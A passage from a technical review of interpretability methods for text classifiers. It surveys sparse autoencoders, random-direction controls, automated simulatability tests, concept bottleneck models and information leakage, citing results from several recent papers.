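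Concepts from the sparse autoencoder scored higher than neurons on every measure, and a TCAV concept for harmful questions scored higher still. The comparison with TCAV is uneven because its score comes from one concept built from chosen examples, while the others are averages over 100 randomly sampled concepts. Human ratings differed less between methods than automatic scores did, since raters seldom gave a 1 or a 5.

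Li and colleagues also measured faithfulness by removing a concept from the representation, or nudging the representation towards it, and recording the change in the model's output. These measures correlated at only 0.0 to 0.3 with the readability measures, so keeping only the most readable concepts does little to select the ones that most affect the model's output.

### One direction, several meanings

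Raters who agree on a name for a concept may still be wrong, because they all see the same examples. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined the same neurons using four collections of text: questions from Quora, two sets of sentences from Wikipedia, and sentences from online novels. They used BERT without training it for any particular task and took the summary vector from its last layer.

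The Quora sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. A researcher with only one of these collections would have been confident in an interpretation that seemed well supported. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

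The control condition is more worrying. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set came from a neuron, a random direction in the representation, or a random draw.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most activating for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Most activating for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
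| Random draw | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this mainly to the geometry of the representation. Sentences with similar meanings lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are often neighbours and have something in common. The four collections also occupy different regions, so each has different sentences at its edge. Some people also see patterns more readily than others. One annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per direction and another recorded 0.56.

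Some directions keep a meaning across collections. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each collection into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. Within a single collection, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections, though this is far more than chance would produce if the collections were independent.

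These results bear directly on the film-review concepts. The method of Yeh and colleagues pulls each concept vector towards a tight group of snippets, so it favours directions whose nearest snippets resemble one another. Readable snippets are therefore weak evidence that a direction is special. All the snippets also came from IMDB. Two easy checks would be to find the snippets nearest to the same vectors in restaurant or book reviews, and to show readers the snippets nearest to random vectors as a control. The illusion may be weaker in a classifier trained for sentiment, because separating songs from stadiums is less useful for that task, but nobody has checked this for these concepts.

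### Automatic readers and their blind spots

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of how networks store many features in few dimensions, repeats the warning about random directions. It adds that a second collection of texts can show that a description is wrong, but not whether the model uses the direction. Researchers have moved to much larger sets of concepts, which language models now describe and score.

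Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the control from random directions to random networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A Llama model described each feature, then had to pick out the passages whose marked tokens had actually activated the feature.

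For the largest model, the readability scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. For the smallest, with 70 million parameters, the random versions scored lower. Scores fell to roughly chance only when every occurrence of a word was given a new random vector. A random network still gives the same word a consistent starting vector, so an autoencoder can find features for single words, which are easy to describe. Features from random networks responded to fewer distinct tokens than those from trained ones, but the readability score did not reflect this difference.

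People would also reject some features that score well on automatic measures. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied the 16,384 features of an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-9b. Three interpretability researchers each labelled about a hundred features by hand, and a small classifier extended the labels to the rest. By this count, 45% to 51% of the features had accurate descriptions. This estimate is rough because the extended labels often differed from those that one of the paper's authors, with help from a language model, had given to a reference set of 233 features.

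In the reference set, a rule based only on automatic scores classified 58% of the features with no coherent pattern as well explained. The three researchers correctly identified 67% to 87% of these features, but they also rejected more of the good ones than the rule did. One researcher noticed an arbitrary split between two features. One responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the other responded only to "state". Rating each concept separately could not reveal this fault, because both descriptions were accurate.

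Part of the trouble is that machine-written descriptions mainly reflect the examples that activate a feature most strongly and miss the weaker ones, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports. A stricter check compares the description with both the text that activates the feature and the effect of changing the feature on the model's output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled as negative emotion that responded to words such as "grief" and, when strengthened, turned a cheerful story about summer into a sorrowful one. For some other features, neither the activations nor the effects on the model's output matched the description.

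### Predicting the classifier from its concepts

A readable concept may still be useless for predicting what a classifier will do. Simulatability tests measure usefulness directly by having a reader study the explanation and then predict the classifier's outputs on new texts. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) knew of no earlier test of this kind for concept-based explanations when they wrote *ConSim*. They replaced the human reader with a language model, called the simulator, which let them run more than 20,000 variations for about seven dollars.

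Each test uses 40 texts. The simulator can study 20 of them with the classifier's predictions, then must predict the classifier's output for the other 20. Its score is the share it gets right. It gets no explanations for the second group, because they could reveal the answer. The classifier mislabels about half of the 40 texts, so a simulator that ignores the classifier and always gives the true label should score about 50%.

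Three conditions include explanations and two serve as baselines:

| Condition | Examples with predictions | Concepts for each class | Concepts for each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, task description only | No | No | No |
| Baseline with examples | Yes | No | No |
| Class concepts only | No | Yes | No |
| Class concepts with examples | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

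Every condition also has an anonymised version, which replaces class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". This is meant to stop the simulator from classifying the texts itself.

A published prompt for a classifier of short biographies shows what the simulator receives. Each concept appears as the five words that activate it most, with plus or minus signs for its importance to each class, as calculated by the gradient-times-input rule. Two concepts count towards "dentist". The words for one are "dentistry", "dentist", "dental", "tooth" and "teeth", and the words for the other are "patel", "bangalore", "delhi", "nagar" and "india". Readers learn almost nothing new from the first, but the second suggests that the classifier associates words linked to India with dentists, which few people would guess.

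Poché and colleagues produced explanations for versions of DistilBERT (a smaller BERT), T5 and Llama 3 on four datasets: biographies, two sets of film reviews, and tweets labelled by emotion. They took concepts from the layer just before the output, using five extraction methods, and added the raw neurons as a sixth set. One method, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), builds each representation only by adding parts. It needs representations without negative numbers, so they could use it only on specially trained versions of DistilBERT and T5. Another, singular value decomposition (SVD), is closely related to PCA.

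Scores from different settings are not comparable, so Poché and colleagues compared methods in pairs under identical settings and ranked them by the number of pairings they won. With GPT-4o-mini as the simulator, the ranks were:

| Method | All settings | Biographies | IMDB | Rotten Tomatoes | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMF | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
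| Independent component analysis | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Raw neurons | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| No explanation | 5 | 7 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PCA | 6 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| SVD | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |

NMF also came first with two Gemini models as simulators. But on IMDB, it was the only method that ranked above giving no explanation. Lists of activating words worked better than short labels that another language model proposed.

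The completeness-aware method was not among the six, but Poché and colleagues did calculate Yeh and colleagues' completeness score for each set of concepts. Methods that did better on completeness and similar measures of fidelity tended to rank higher for simulatability, as did methods with fewer or less overlapping concepts. But the relationship is loose, since SVD did better than other methods on several of the existing measures and still came last for simulatability, just behind PCA. A set of concepts can evidently preserve a classifier's decisions well and still be of little help to a reader. SVD and PCA both pack as much information as possible into each direction, and Poché and colleagues suggest that sparse or purely additive concepts are easier to use.

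The improvement over the baselines came entirely from the conditions with anonymised class names. When the simulator was given the real names, explanations made no reliable difference, and Poché and colleagues already suspected that GPT-4o-mini was not using the concepts and was classifying the texts itself.

### How a simulator can bypass the explanation

Poché and Jourdan, who both worked on ConSim, followed up this suspicion with a new group. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a newer simulator, Qwen-3.5-9B, and ten times as many random selections of texts, using six datasets and one ready-made classifier for each. It then compared Qwen with three other simulators, and tested word-importance scores and written justifications alongside concepts.

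With real class names, a simulator that received only the task description, without examples, predictions or explanations, scored above 0.7 on several datasets. A simulator that matched the classifier on every correctly classified text but on none of its mistakes would score 0.5, so a score of 0.7 means that the simulator also reproduced at least 40% of the mistakes. Presumably many of these texts are ambiguous or have doubtful labels, so any competent reader would make the same "mistakes". Simulatability can therefore be high without any information about the particular classifier.

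Adding information changed little, and predictions under any two conditions were the same for 77% to 90% of texts. For three of the four simulators, concepts generally raised the score by one to three percentage points, and some of these gains were statistically reliable. Word-importance scores produced reliable gains with only one simulator, and written justifications with none. With the fourth simulator, Llama 3.1 8B, every kind of explanation lowered the average score.

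The IMDB results most clearly suggest that the simulators classified the reviews independently instead of predicting the classifier's output. With only the task description, or with class concepts added, every simulator gave the true label for more than 90% of the reviews, but across all conditions they matched the classifier on only 45% to 53%. Explicitly telling Qwen to reproduce another classifier's output, even where its own label would differ, generally made its scores worse.

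The quality of the concepts hardly mattered either. For a classifier that distinguishes dentists, physicians and surgeons, SVD's leading concept for "dentist" was a list of academic words that counted against the class, while the sparse autoencoder's was "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth" and similar terms, which counted in its favour. Yet both methods had an average score of 0.712. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator did less well without them.

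These results do not show whether the concepts contain little useful information or the simulators use them poorly. The simulators had at most about 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also be better at classifying the texts without one.

### What the anonymised scores reward

Hiding the class names removes this shortcut but creates another, because an explanation can then help readers just by revealing which class each anonymous label stands for. Poché and colleagues demonstrated this in 2026 with a deliberately empty explanation that has one concept per class, named after the class. With real class names, readers learn only that the classifier predicts "surgeon" because of the concept "surgeon", and the explanation scored within 0.002 of no explanation. With anonymous names, they learn that Class_0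 is associated with "surgeon".

This empty explanation beat every real method in the anonymised conditions. On average, it scored 0.138 higher than no explanation and 0.022 higher than the sparse autoencoder, the best of the real methods. The autoencoder's gain over no explanation was therefore about 0.116, less than the gain from the class names alone, and all of it could come from readers working out which class is which. Replacing the class names inside the explanations would not solve this problem, because readers can identify the dentists from "teeth" as well as from "dentist".

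The same doubt applies to ConSim's original ranking. In its published prompt, nine of the ten occupations have a concept whose five words include the occupation's own name. NMF may have ranked first because it is good at finding one direction per class. A linear head's weight vectors, the earlier example of a circular explanation, provide exactly one direction per class.

Much of the pattern in the scores ConSim reported has held up. On the four datasets closest to the original ones, the sparse autoencoder, independent component analysis and a variant of NMF again ranked above no explanation, with PCA and SVD near the bottom. Word lists again did better than an alternative, this time descriptions written by a language model. However, the anonymised ranking can no longer be read as a measure of how well each method conveys a classifier's behaviour. Poché and colleagues now recommend including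 the class-name explanation as a baseline, testing more of the classifier's mistakes, using several simulators, and choosing tasks that a language model cannot easily solve on its own.

### Usefulness to a reader and use by the classifier

A simulatability test with these safeguards can show that an explanation helps a particular kind of reader predict a classifier on texts like those tested. This is useful because anticipating mistakes is one of the main reasons to explain a classifier. It is still unclear whether the results for language models carry over to people. Poché and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had no proof that human readers would rank the methods the same way.

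Such a test cannot show that the classifier uses the concept. A reader who has learned to expect a negative prediction from scornful language would still guess the invented classifier's predictions well on ordinary reviews, even though that classifier relies only on typed ratings. The HI-Concept annotator study has the same limitation.

A poor result is also hard to interpret, because readers see five words or a few snippets instead of a direction in a space with hundreds of dimensions. If the prediction head relies on a direction that no short list of words describes well, the concept will look useless even though it is faithful to the computation.

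Asking readers about edited texts would bring the two questions closer together. In their 2026 survey of earlier work, Poché and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. The reader sees a text, the classifier's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited version of the text. The test would still need a baseline without explanations, because readers can predict some changes unaided, such as a ruder waiter lowering a restaurant's rating. The most informative edits would test behavior that readers wouldn't guess, such as whether replacing Delhi with Denver in a biography makes the classifier less likely to answer "dentist".

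## Sparse dictionaries and concept bottlenecks in language models

Yeh and colleagues wanted a set of concepts small enough to read and complete enough to reproduce a classifier's decisions. This was plausible for sorting film reviews into two classes. But a language model predicts the next word from tens of thousands of candidates, and no one expects four directions, or even fifty, to reproduce its predictions. Later researchers have mostly kept one of these goals and relaxed the other. Sparse autoencoders are meant to account for nearly everything in the representation, but they produce far too many concepts to read. Concept bottlenecks keep the set small and force the decision to depend on it, which requires building a new classifier.

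### How a sparse autoencoder learns its directions

Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis that a network represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. It can do this by giving the features overlapping directions, as long as only a few of them occur at once. If the hypothesis is right, PCA and other methods that return at most one direction per dimension cannot separate all the features.

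Write Φ for the vector that a model computes for one token. The autoencoder turns it into a long list of concept scores, z, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

z = σ(W_enc Φ + b_enc) and Φ̂ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of the matrix W_dec is one direction in the dictionary, and z gives the amount of each direction to add. The function σ sets negative scores to zero. Training minimises

‖Φ − Φ̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

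where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second, the sum of the scores, pushes most of them to zero. Newer versions control the number of active directions more directly. TopK keeps only the k largest scores, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each direction, much like the threshold β in the method of Yeh and colleagues.

In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) trained a typical small sparse dictionary on a BERT classifier of news articles. Each token's vector has 768 numbers, and the dictionary has 6,144 directions, of which exactly 8 are active for any token. Dictionaries for larger models can have a million directions.

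Sparse dictionary scores preserve the strength of a concept, which Yeh and colleagues' scores largely discard, so a mild complaint and a furious one get different scores. The decoder can only add directions together, whereas Yeh and colleagues' recovery network can learn to infer one feature from another. But the standard training objective favors directions that account for much of the representation, whether or not later layers use them, because it includes neither labels nor the model's outputs.

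### Putting the rebuilt representation back

To test an autoencoder, researchers replace the model's real vectors with the rebuilt ones, let the remaining layers run and measure how much worse the model predicts the next token. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the "loss recovered" as

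(H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀),

where H_orig is the model's ordinary loss, H* its loss with the rebuilt vectors and H₀ its loss when zeros replace the vectors. As *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains, a score of 1 means that the reconstruction does as well as the original, 0 means that it does no better than zeros, and a negative score means that it does worse.

This has the same form as the completeness score, with zeros in place of random guessing and loss in place of accuracy. It is even closer to the first of the two definitions in the 2019 version, η⁽¹⁾, which also compares losses and uses a vector of zeros as its baseline. The two formulas differ only in the task and in how the vectors are rebuilt.

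*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives recent figures for nine models. In the "bypass" version, the first principal component of the vectors goes around the autoencoder and rejoins the reconstruction afterwards. These are five of the results, in nats (units of natural logarithm) per token:

| Model | Ordinary loss | Increase with rebuilt vectors | Increase with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
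| GPT-2 | 3.958 | 0.081 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.967 | 0.238 | 0.213 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.725 | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.510 | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.884 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

For Llama, the typical probability of the correct token (its geometric mean) falls from about 6.6% to 6.0%. For Pythia-6.9B, it falls by about a fifth. The two models would look much more alike if these results were expressed as loss recovered. For example, if replacing the activations with zeros raised both models' losses to 12 nats, Llama would score 0.99 and Pythia 0.97. The raw increase in loss is more informative, because a very bad baseline makes almost any reconstruction look nearly complete.

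Importance can be spread very unevenly over the representation. In Qwen, handling a single direction separately removed 44% of the damage, although in most of the other models it removed 11% or less.

Reconstruction error is therefore a poor substitute for running the model, even though the theorem of Kůr and colleagues guarantees that a small enough error does little harm. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with about 16,000 and 65,000 directions on every layer of a small Qwen3 model. The autoencoders explained a substantial share of the variance in almost every layer. The model's performance with reconstructed activations varied much more. It was close to the original in the first two layers, dropped markedly in the next few and then gradually recovered. Allowing more directions to be active hardly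 changed the explained variance but generally improved the model's predictions.

### Better scores and practical tests

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active direction each. It would contain a direction for every vector, and nobody would learn anything from it. Real dictionaries are finite, but the example shows why a high recovery score needs support from other tests.

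Karvonen and colleagues therefore trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, mainly on Gemma-2-2B, and compared them on eight measures. These include loss recovered, the accuracy of machine-written descriptions, and several tests of whether a concept has its own small group of directions.

In one of these tests, researchers try to repair a linear text classifier that should identify people's professions but has also learned to rely on gender. They set the autoencoder's directions most related to gender to zero, usually 20 of them, and check whether the classifier becomes better at identifying professions. If the autoencoder has spread gender over hundreds of directions, removing 20 will not help much.

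Another test checks for absorption, a fault that the pressure for sparsity encourages. A direction for words beginning with S may activate on 95% of such words but not on the rest, because a more specific direction activates on those instead. The autoencoder then needs one fewer active direction for those words. A reader who looks only at the strongest examples would name the direction correctly but miss the exceptions.

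As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 directions, both description accuracy and loss recovered generally improved. But for most types of autoencoder, absorption worsened and the unwanted correlation became harder to remove. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger dictionaries split concepts into fragments. The exception was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow concepts together in a nested dictionary. It did best on five of the eight measures at ordinary levels of sparsity, although it recovered slightly less of the loss than the closest alternatives.

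Anyone choosing between these autoencoders by loss recovered would have rejected Matryoshka, even though it was better for most practical purposes. However, its advantage in removing correlations did not appear on the much smaller Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues report that simpler methods beat all the autoencoders on several of the tasks.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested whether good reconstruction means that an autoencoder has found the right directions (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). They planted 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, and the fourth,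 TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

This bias matters for classifiers because an important feature can be rare. If only one review in fifty contains a typed rating such as "2 out of 10", an autoencoder can reconstruct most reviews well without a direction for ratings, even if the classifier always follows a rating when there is one.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained autoencoders on real language models while holding parts of them at or near random values. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The scores of these restricted autoencoders were close to those of fully trained ones:

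| Measure | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of machine-written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The restriction still allows some learning, because a similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, so up to 36% of its squared length can be learned. The results show that these four measures can barely detect a severe limit on learning, but not that random directions are as good as trained ones. Heap and colleagues' results for models with random weights, described earlier, suggest the same.

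### Sparse autoencoders for text classifiers

Kerrigan and colleagues had 6,144 directions, more than they could expect anyone to read. Their tool, SAEfarer, collects the articles that activate each direction and counts their predicted and true labels. Users can then rank the directions, for example by the share of activating articles that are about technology but that the classifier labelled as business. A highly ranked direction is associated with that mistake but may not contribute to it. For a single prediction, the share is close to what Feng and colleagues call sufficiency.

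Five PhD students who studied interpretability each spent 30 minutes using the tool to explore the news classifier. They found the rankings helpful, but some could not interpret certain directions or reproduce their behaviour. A snippet copied into the test box might not activate a direction in the same way, because words elsewhere in the article had influenced the original vectors. One participant thought that the quality of the autoencoders would limit the tool's usefulness. Ordinary users would probably find the tool harder to use, since the participants knew the technique well.

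Le Bail and colleagues return to a short list. Their method, ClassifSAE, trains an autoencoder on one vector per text: BERT's summary vector, or the vector just before a generative model gives its label. It sets aside a small block of concept scores, z_class, and trains a simple classifier to reproduce the original model's decisions from that block alone. The objective is

λ₁ L_SAE + λ₂ L_class + λ₃ L_sparse,

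where L_SAE is mainly the reconstruction error and L_class is the simple classifier's error in predicting the model's labels. L_sparse penalises any concept that is active in more than about 10% of the texts in a batch. On IMDB, where half the reviews are positive, this limit discourages a concept that simply means "positive", because such a concept would have to be active in half the texts. Several concepts could still divide the positive reviews among themselves without identifying reasons for the decision.

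For the evaluation, Le Bail and colleagues set all scores outside the chosen block to zero and pass the rebuilt vector to the original model's remaining layers. The following figures are averages over all their classifiers and datasets, again with 20 concepts per method. Coherence is the similarity in meaning between the texts that activate a concept, measured in standard deviations above an average pair of texts.

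| Method | Recovery accuracy | Labels flipped by removing a concept | Coherence | Texts in which a concept is active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent component analysis | 98.2% | 3.1% | 0.02 | 100% |
| Completeness-aware method | 94.8% | 3.4% | 0.28 | 32% |
| HI-Concept | 99.2% | 21.0% | 0.12 | 51% |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 94.9% | 6.9% | 0.19 | 30% |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9% | 13.4% | 0.41 | 9% |

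No method is best on every measure. HI-Concept recovers almost all the predictions, but its typical concept is active in half the texts, which have little in common. ClassifSAE's concepts are the most coherent, but its recovery is about two percentage points lower. Independent component analysis recovers nearly as much as HI-Concept, but its concepts are always active and barely coherent. A user who chose by recovery alone would pass over ClassifSAE for concepts that are much harder to interpret.

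Part of ClassifSAE's advantage over the completeness-aware method also comes from a limit on activity that the other method lacks. As in the earlier removal tests, the flip rates describe the reconstruction more directly than they describe the original classifier. Training ClassifSAE on news articles with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model took 14 minutes, compared with 46 for the completeness-aware method and 84 for HI-Concept, because ClassifSAE does not run any of the language model's layers during training.

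### The part left unexplained

ClassifSAE's 20 concepts fail to reproduce about 3% of the model's predictions, and for those texts the explanation describes a different decision from the one the model made. These may well be borderline or unusual cases, which users tend to care about most. Adding the rest of the dictionary might recover some of these predictions, but it would make the list of concepts long.

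Even a full dictionary leaves a residual, Φ − Φ̂, that its directions do not account for. Researchers who edit a concept sometimes add this residual back so that any change in the output comes from the edit and not from poor reconstruction. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes one such experiment. The method is sensible, but the model then relies partly on information that the dictionary does not describe, so a successful edit is not evidence that the dictionary is complete.

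Researchers can measure a residual's effect by running the model with and without it and reporting the difference, as in the tests of loss. Unexplained information can be harder to find in a concept bottleneck, because it may be encoded in the concept scores.

### Building a bottleneck until it is complete

A concept bottleneck first predicts from the text which named concepts are present, then predicts the class from those concepts, usually with a simple weighted sum. Designers of text bottlenecks have often asked a large language model for a long list of concepts and used them all. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) proposes CT-CBM, which starts with a few concepts and adds more until the set is sufficient.

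The method begins with an existing text classifier, whose main network stays fixed, and has four steps.

1. A language model with nine billion parameters, Gemma-2-9B, lists the main topics of each text. A clustering algorithm groups similar topics, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", and Gemma names each group, in this case "supernatural entities".
2. Each candidate concept receives a score, which is its importance to the classifier multiplied by how easily one can detect it in the representation. The method then chooses a starting set so that at least 99% of the training texts contain one of its concepts. It picks from different clusters of concepts that tend to occur together, so as to avoid near-duplicates.
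3. The method trains two versions of the bottleneck. The plain version predicts the class from the named concepts only. The other also has a residual layer, which passes information from the representation to the output without naming it.
4. If the plain version reaches at least 95% of the other version's performance, the method stops and discards the residual layer. Otherwise it adds another concept from each cluster and repeats the training.

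The score in step 2 uses a concept vector like NeuroFaith's, the difference between two average representations. To measure importance, the method uses integrated gradients, an attribution technique, to estimate how much each number in the representation contributes to the class score, then measures how far these contributions point along the concept vector. To measure detectability, it predicts that a concept is present whenever a text's inner product with the vector is above the median, then calculates the F1 score, which combines the share of these predictions that are right with the share of true cases they find.

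This rule puts rare concepts at a disadvantage because it always marks half the texts as positive. If a concept occurs in a proportion p ≤ 1/2 of texts, even a vector that ranks every text correctly has an F1 score of only 4p/(1 + 2p). For a concept found in 5% of texts, the maximum is 0.18. To get the same overall score as an equally well-ranked concept found in half the texts, it would need to be more than five times as important. A decisive rating that appears in few texts would therefore have little chance of being selected.

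Bhan and colleagues tested CT-CBM on news articles, encyclopedia entries, film synopses, contract clauses and medical abstracts. They compared it with C3M and CB-LLM, two text bottlenecks that use longer lists of concepts. These are the results with BERT:

| Dataset | Accuracy: original classifier | Accuracy: CT-CBM | Concepts: CT-CBM | Concepts: rivals | Detection F1: CT-CBM | Detection F1: C3M | Detection F1: CB-LLM |
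|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 91.0% | 90.6% | 12 | 41 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 56.0 |
| DBpedia | 99.4% | 99.5% | 18 | 63 | 92.9 | 79.5 | 56.0 |
| Ledgar (contracts) | 95.6% | 96.1% | 13 | 78 | 80.2 | 64.7 | 47.7 |
| Medical Abstracts | 62.7% | 56.7% | 15 | 57 | 62.3 | 53.5 | 29.2 |
| Movie Genre | 91.7% | 92.7% | 14 | 68 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 29.8 |

On four of the five datasets, 12 to 18 concepts were enough to come within half a point of the original classifier's accuracy or exceed it. The gain in detection is less clear, because CT-CBM favours easily detected concepts and drops many of the others, while the competing methods have to detect the whole list. The reference labels also come from Gemma rather than people.

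The figures in the table come from C3M's more compute-intensive procedure, in which Gemma checks every text against every concept. When Bhan and colleagues used only the topics from step 1 as labels, CT-CBM's detection score fell from 74.5 to 52.1 on AG News and from 84.5 to 50.4 on Movie Genre, while accuracy barely changed. The bottleneck could evidently classify texts about as well when its concepts matched their labels much less closely.

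### Two meanings of "complete"

CT-CBM uses completeness to decide when to stop building a new classifier. Yeh and colleagues measure how much of an existing classifier's accuracy its own prediction head can recover from the concepts. CT-CBM instead compares two new classifiers, neither of which uses the original head.

Its threshold is also more lenient than it looks, because it does not subtract the accuracy of guessing. Suppose a two-class bottleneck with a residual layer is right 90% of the time. The version without the residual layer passes with 85.5%, which is 95% of 90%. Yeh and colleagues' scale does subtract the accuracy of guessing. With the residual version as the reference, the version without it scores (0.855 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.89 on that scale, below the 0.95 that they recommend.

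A set can pass this test and still lose much of the original classifier's performance. On the medical abstracts, for example, CT-CBM's accuracy is 56.7%, only about 90% of the original 62.7%. Presumably, either the version with the residual layer also fell short of the original, or the comparison came out differently on the texts used for stopping.

A control experiment is more revealing. Bhan and colleagues replaced the importance scores with random numbers and repeated the procedure ten times:

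| Dataset | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: random importance | Concepts: normal | Concepts: random importance | Detection F1: normal | Detection F1: random importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 90.6% | 90.5% | 12 | 13.5 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| DBpedia | 99.5% | 99.5% | 18 | 18.9 | 92.9 | 78.6 |
| Movie Genre | 92.7% | 91.7% | 14 | 14.1 | 84.5 | 71.9 |

Random importance scores gave nearly the same accuracy with about the same number of concepts. The random version still chose concepts from different clusters that together covered the texts, which may be enough for topics as distinct as sport and business. But if many different sets of a dozen concepts can pass the test, passing it is little evidence that any one set contains what the original classifier relied on.

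### How concept scores leak information

A bottleneck can also reach high accuracy because its scores encode more information than the concepts they are named after. Suppose a film-review bottleneck scores the concept "mentions the acting" at 0.9 when a review praises the acting and 0.8 when it criticises the acting. Both scores correctly indicate that the review mentions the acting, but the second stage can separate praise from criticism with a threshold of 0.85. The explanation would then attribute a positive verdict to the mere mention of acting.

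Researchers call this information leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage about the task as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. C is the true value of a concept, Ĉ is the bottleneck's representation of it and Y is the class. A concept can also leak information about other concepts.

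Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, demonstrate leakage with four clusters of points at heights of about −2, −1, 1 and 2. The concept is present in the upper two clusters, and the classes alternate from one cluster to the next, so knowing whether the concept is present doesn't help predict the class. A classifier that received the concept as a probability was still right 85.6% of the time, because the probability increases with height and so indicates which of the four clusters a point belongs to. When Lockhart and colleagues rounded the probability to yes or no, accuracy fell to 49.5%, about the level of guessing.

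They also repeated an earlier experiment with handwritten digits. The bottleneck had concepts only for the digits 3 and 4, and they removed every 3 and 4 from the data. The bottleneck's scores should have been useless for telling odd digits from even ones, but accuracy was 67.3% when the scores were probabilities and 50.5% when they were rounded.

Rounding stops this kind of leakage but discards legitimate uncertainty. In another of their artificial datasets, one class consists of points for which the concept is truly ambiguous, so a probability near 0.5 is a good reason to choose that class. Rounding reduced accuracy on this dataset from 99.7% to 51.9%. Lockhart and colleagues instead run the concept predictor many times with some of its neurons randomly switched off, round each result and average the answers. This brought accuracy back to 95.2% on the ambiguous data and kept it at 49.7%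 on the four clusters. Averaging without rounding did not prevent the leakage, since accuracy on the four clusters was still 83.7%.

These tests are small and artificial. On real data, leakage is hard to notice because it does not directly affect the model's performance, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) explains. That paper trains one classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted scores, and treats any advantage for the scores as leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a different check, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the bottleneck. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images or classes, so any accuracy above chance must come from leakage. The paper found strong leakage in a bottleneck built without human concept labels, because its final stage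 read the class from continuous scores.

A bottleneck model can have a low leakage score because its decisions do not depend on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied two published leakage measures to four bottleneck designs. The design with the lowest leakage, close to zero on both measures, predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts.

CT-CBM's training offers some protection against leakage, since the residual layer can absorb extra information that would otherwise enter the concept scores. But Bhan and colleagues' three measures, accuracy, detection and the number of concepts, do not test for leakage, and their examples give some reason to check for it. Changing "stock" to "man" in one article moved the prediction from business to sport, and "Acronyms/initials" became the dominant concept. Changing "Pfizer" to "NVIDIA" and "Celebrex" to "AI" in another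 moved it from business to technology through the concept "Security and identification methods". Bhan and colleagues read the first case as the classifier misunderstanding a concept. The concepts could also be misnamed, if their scores track something broader, such as whether an article resembles sports or technology news.

### Whether leakage is always a fault

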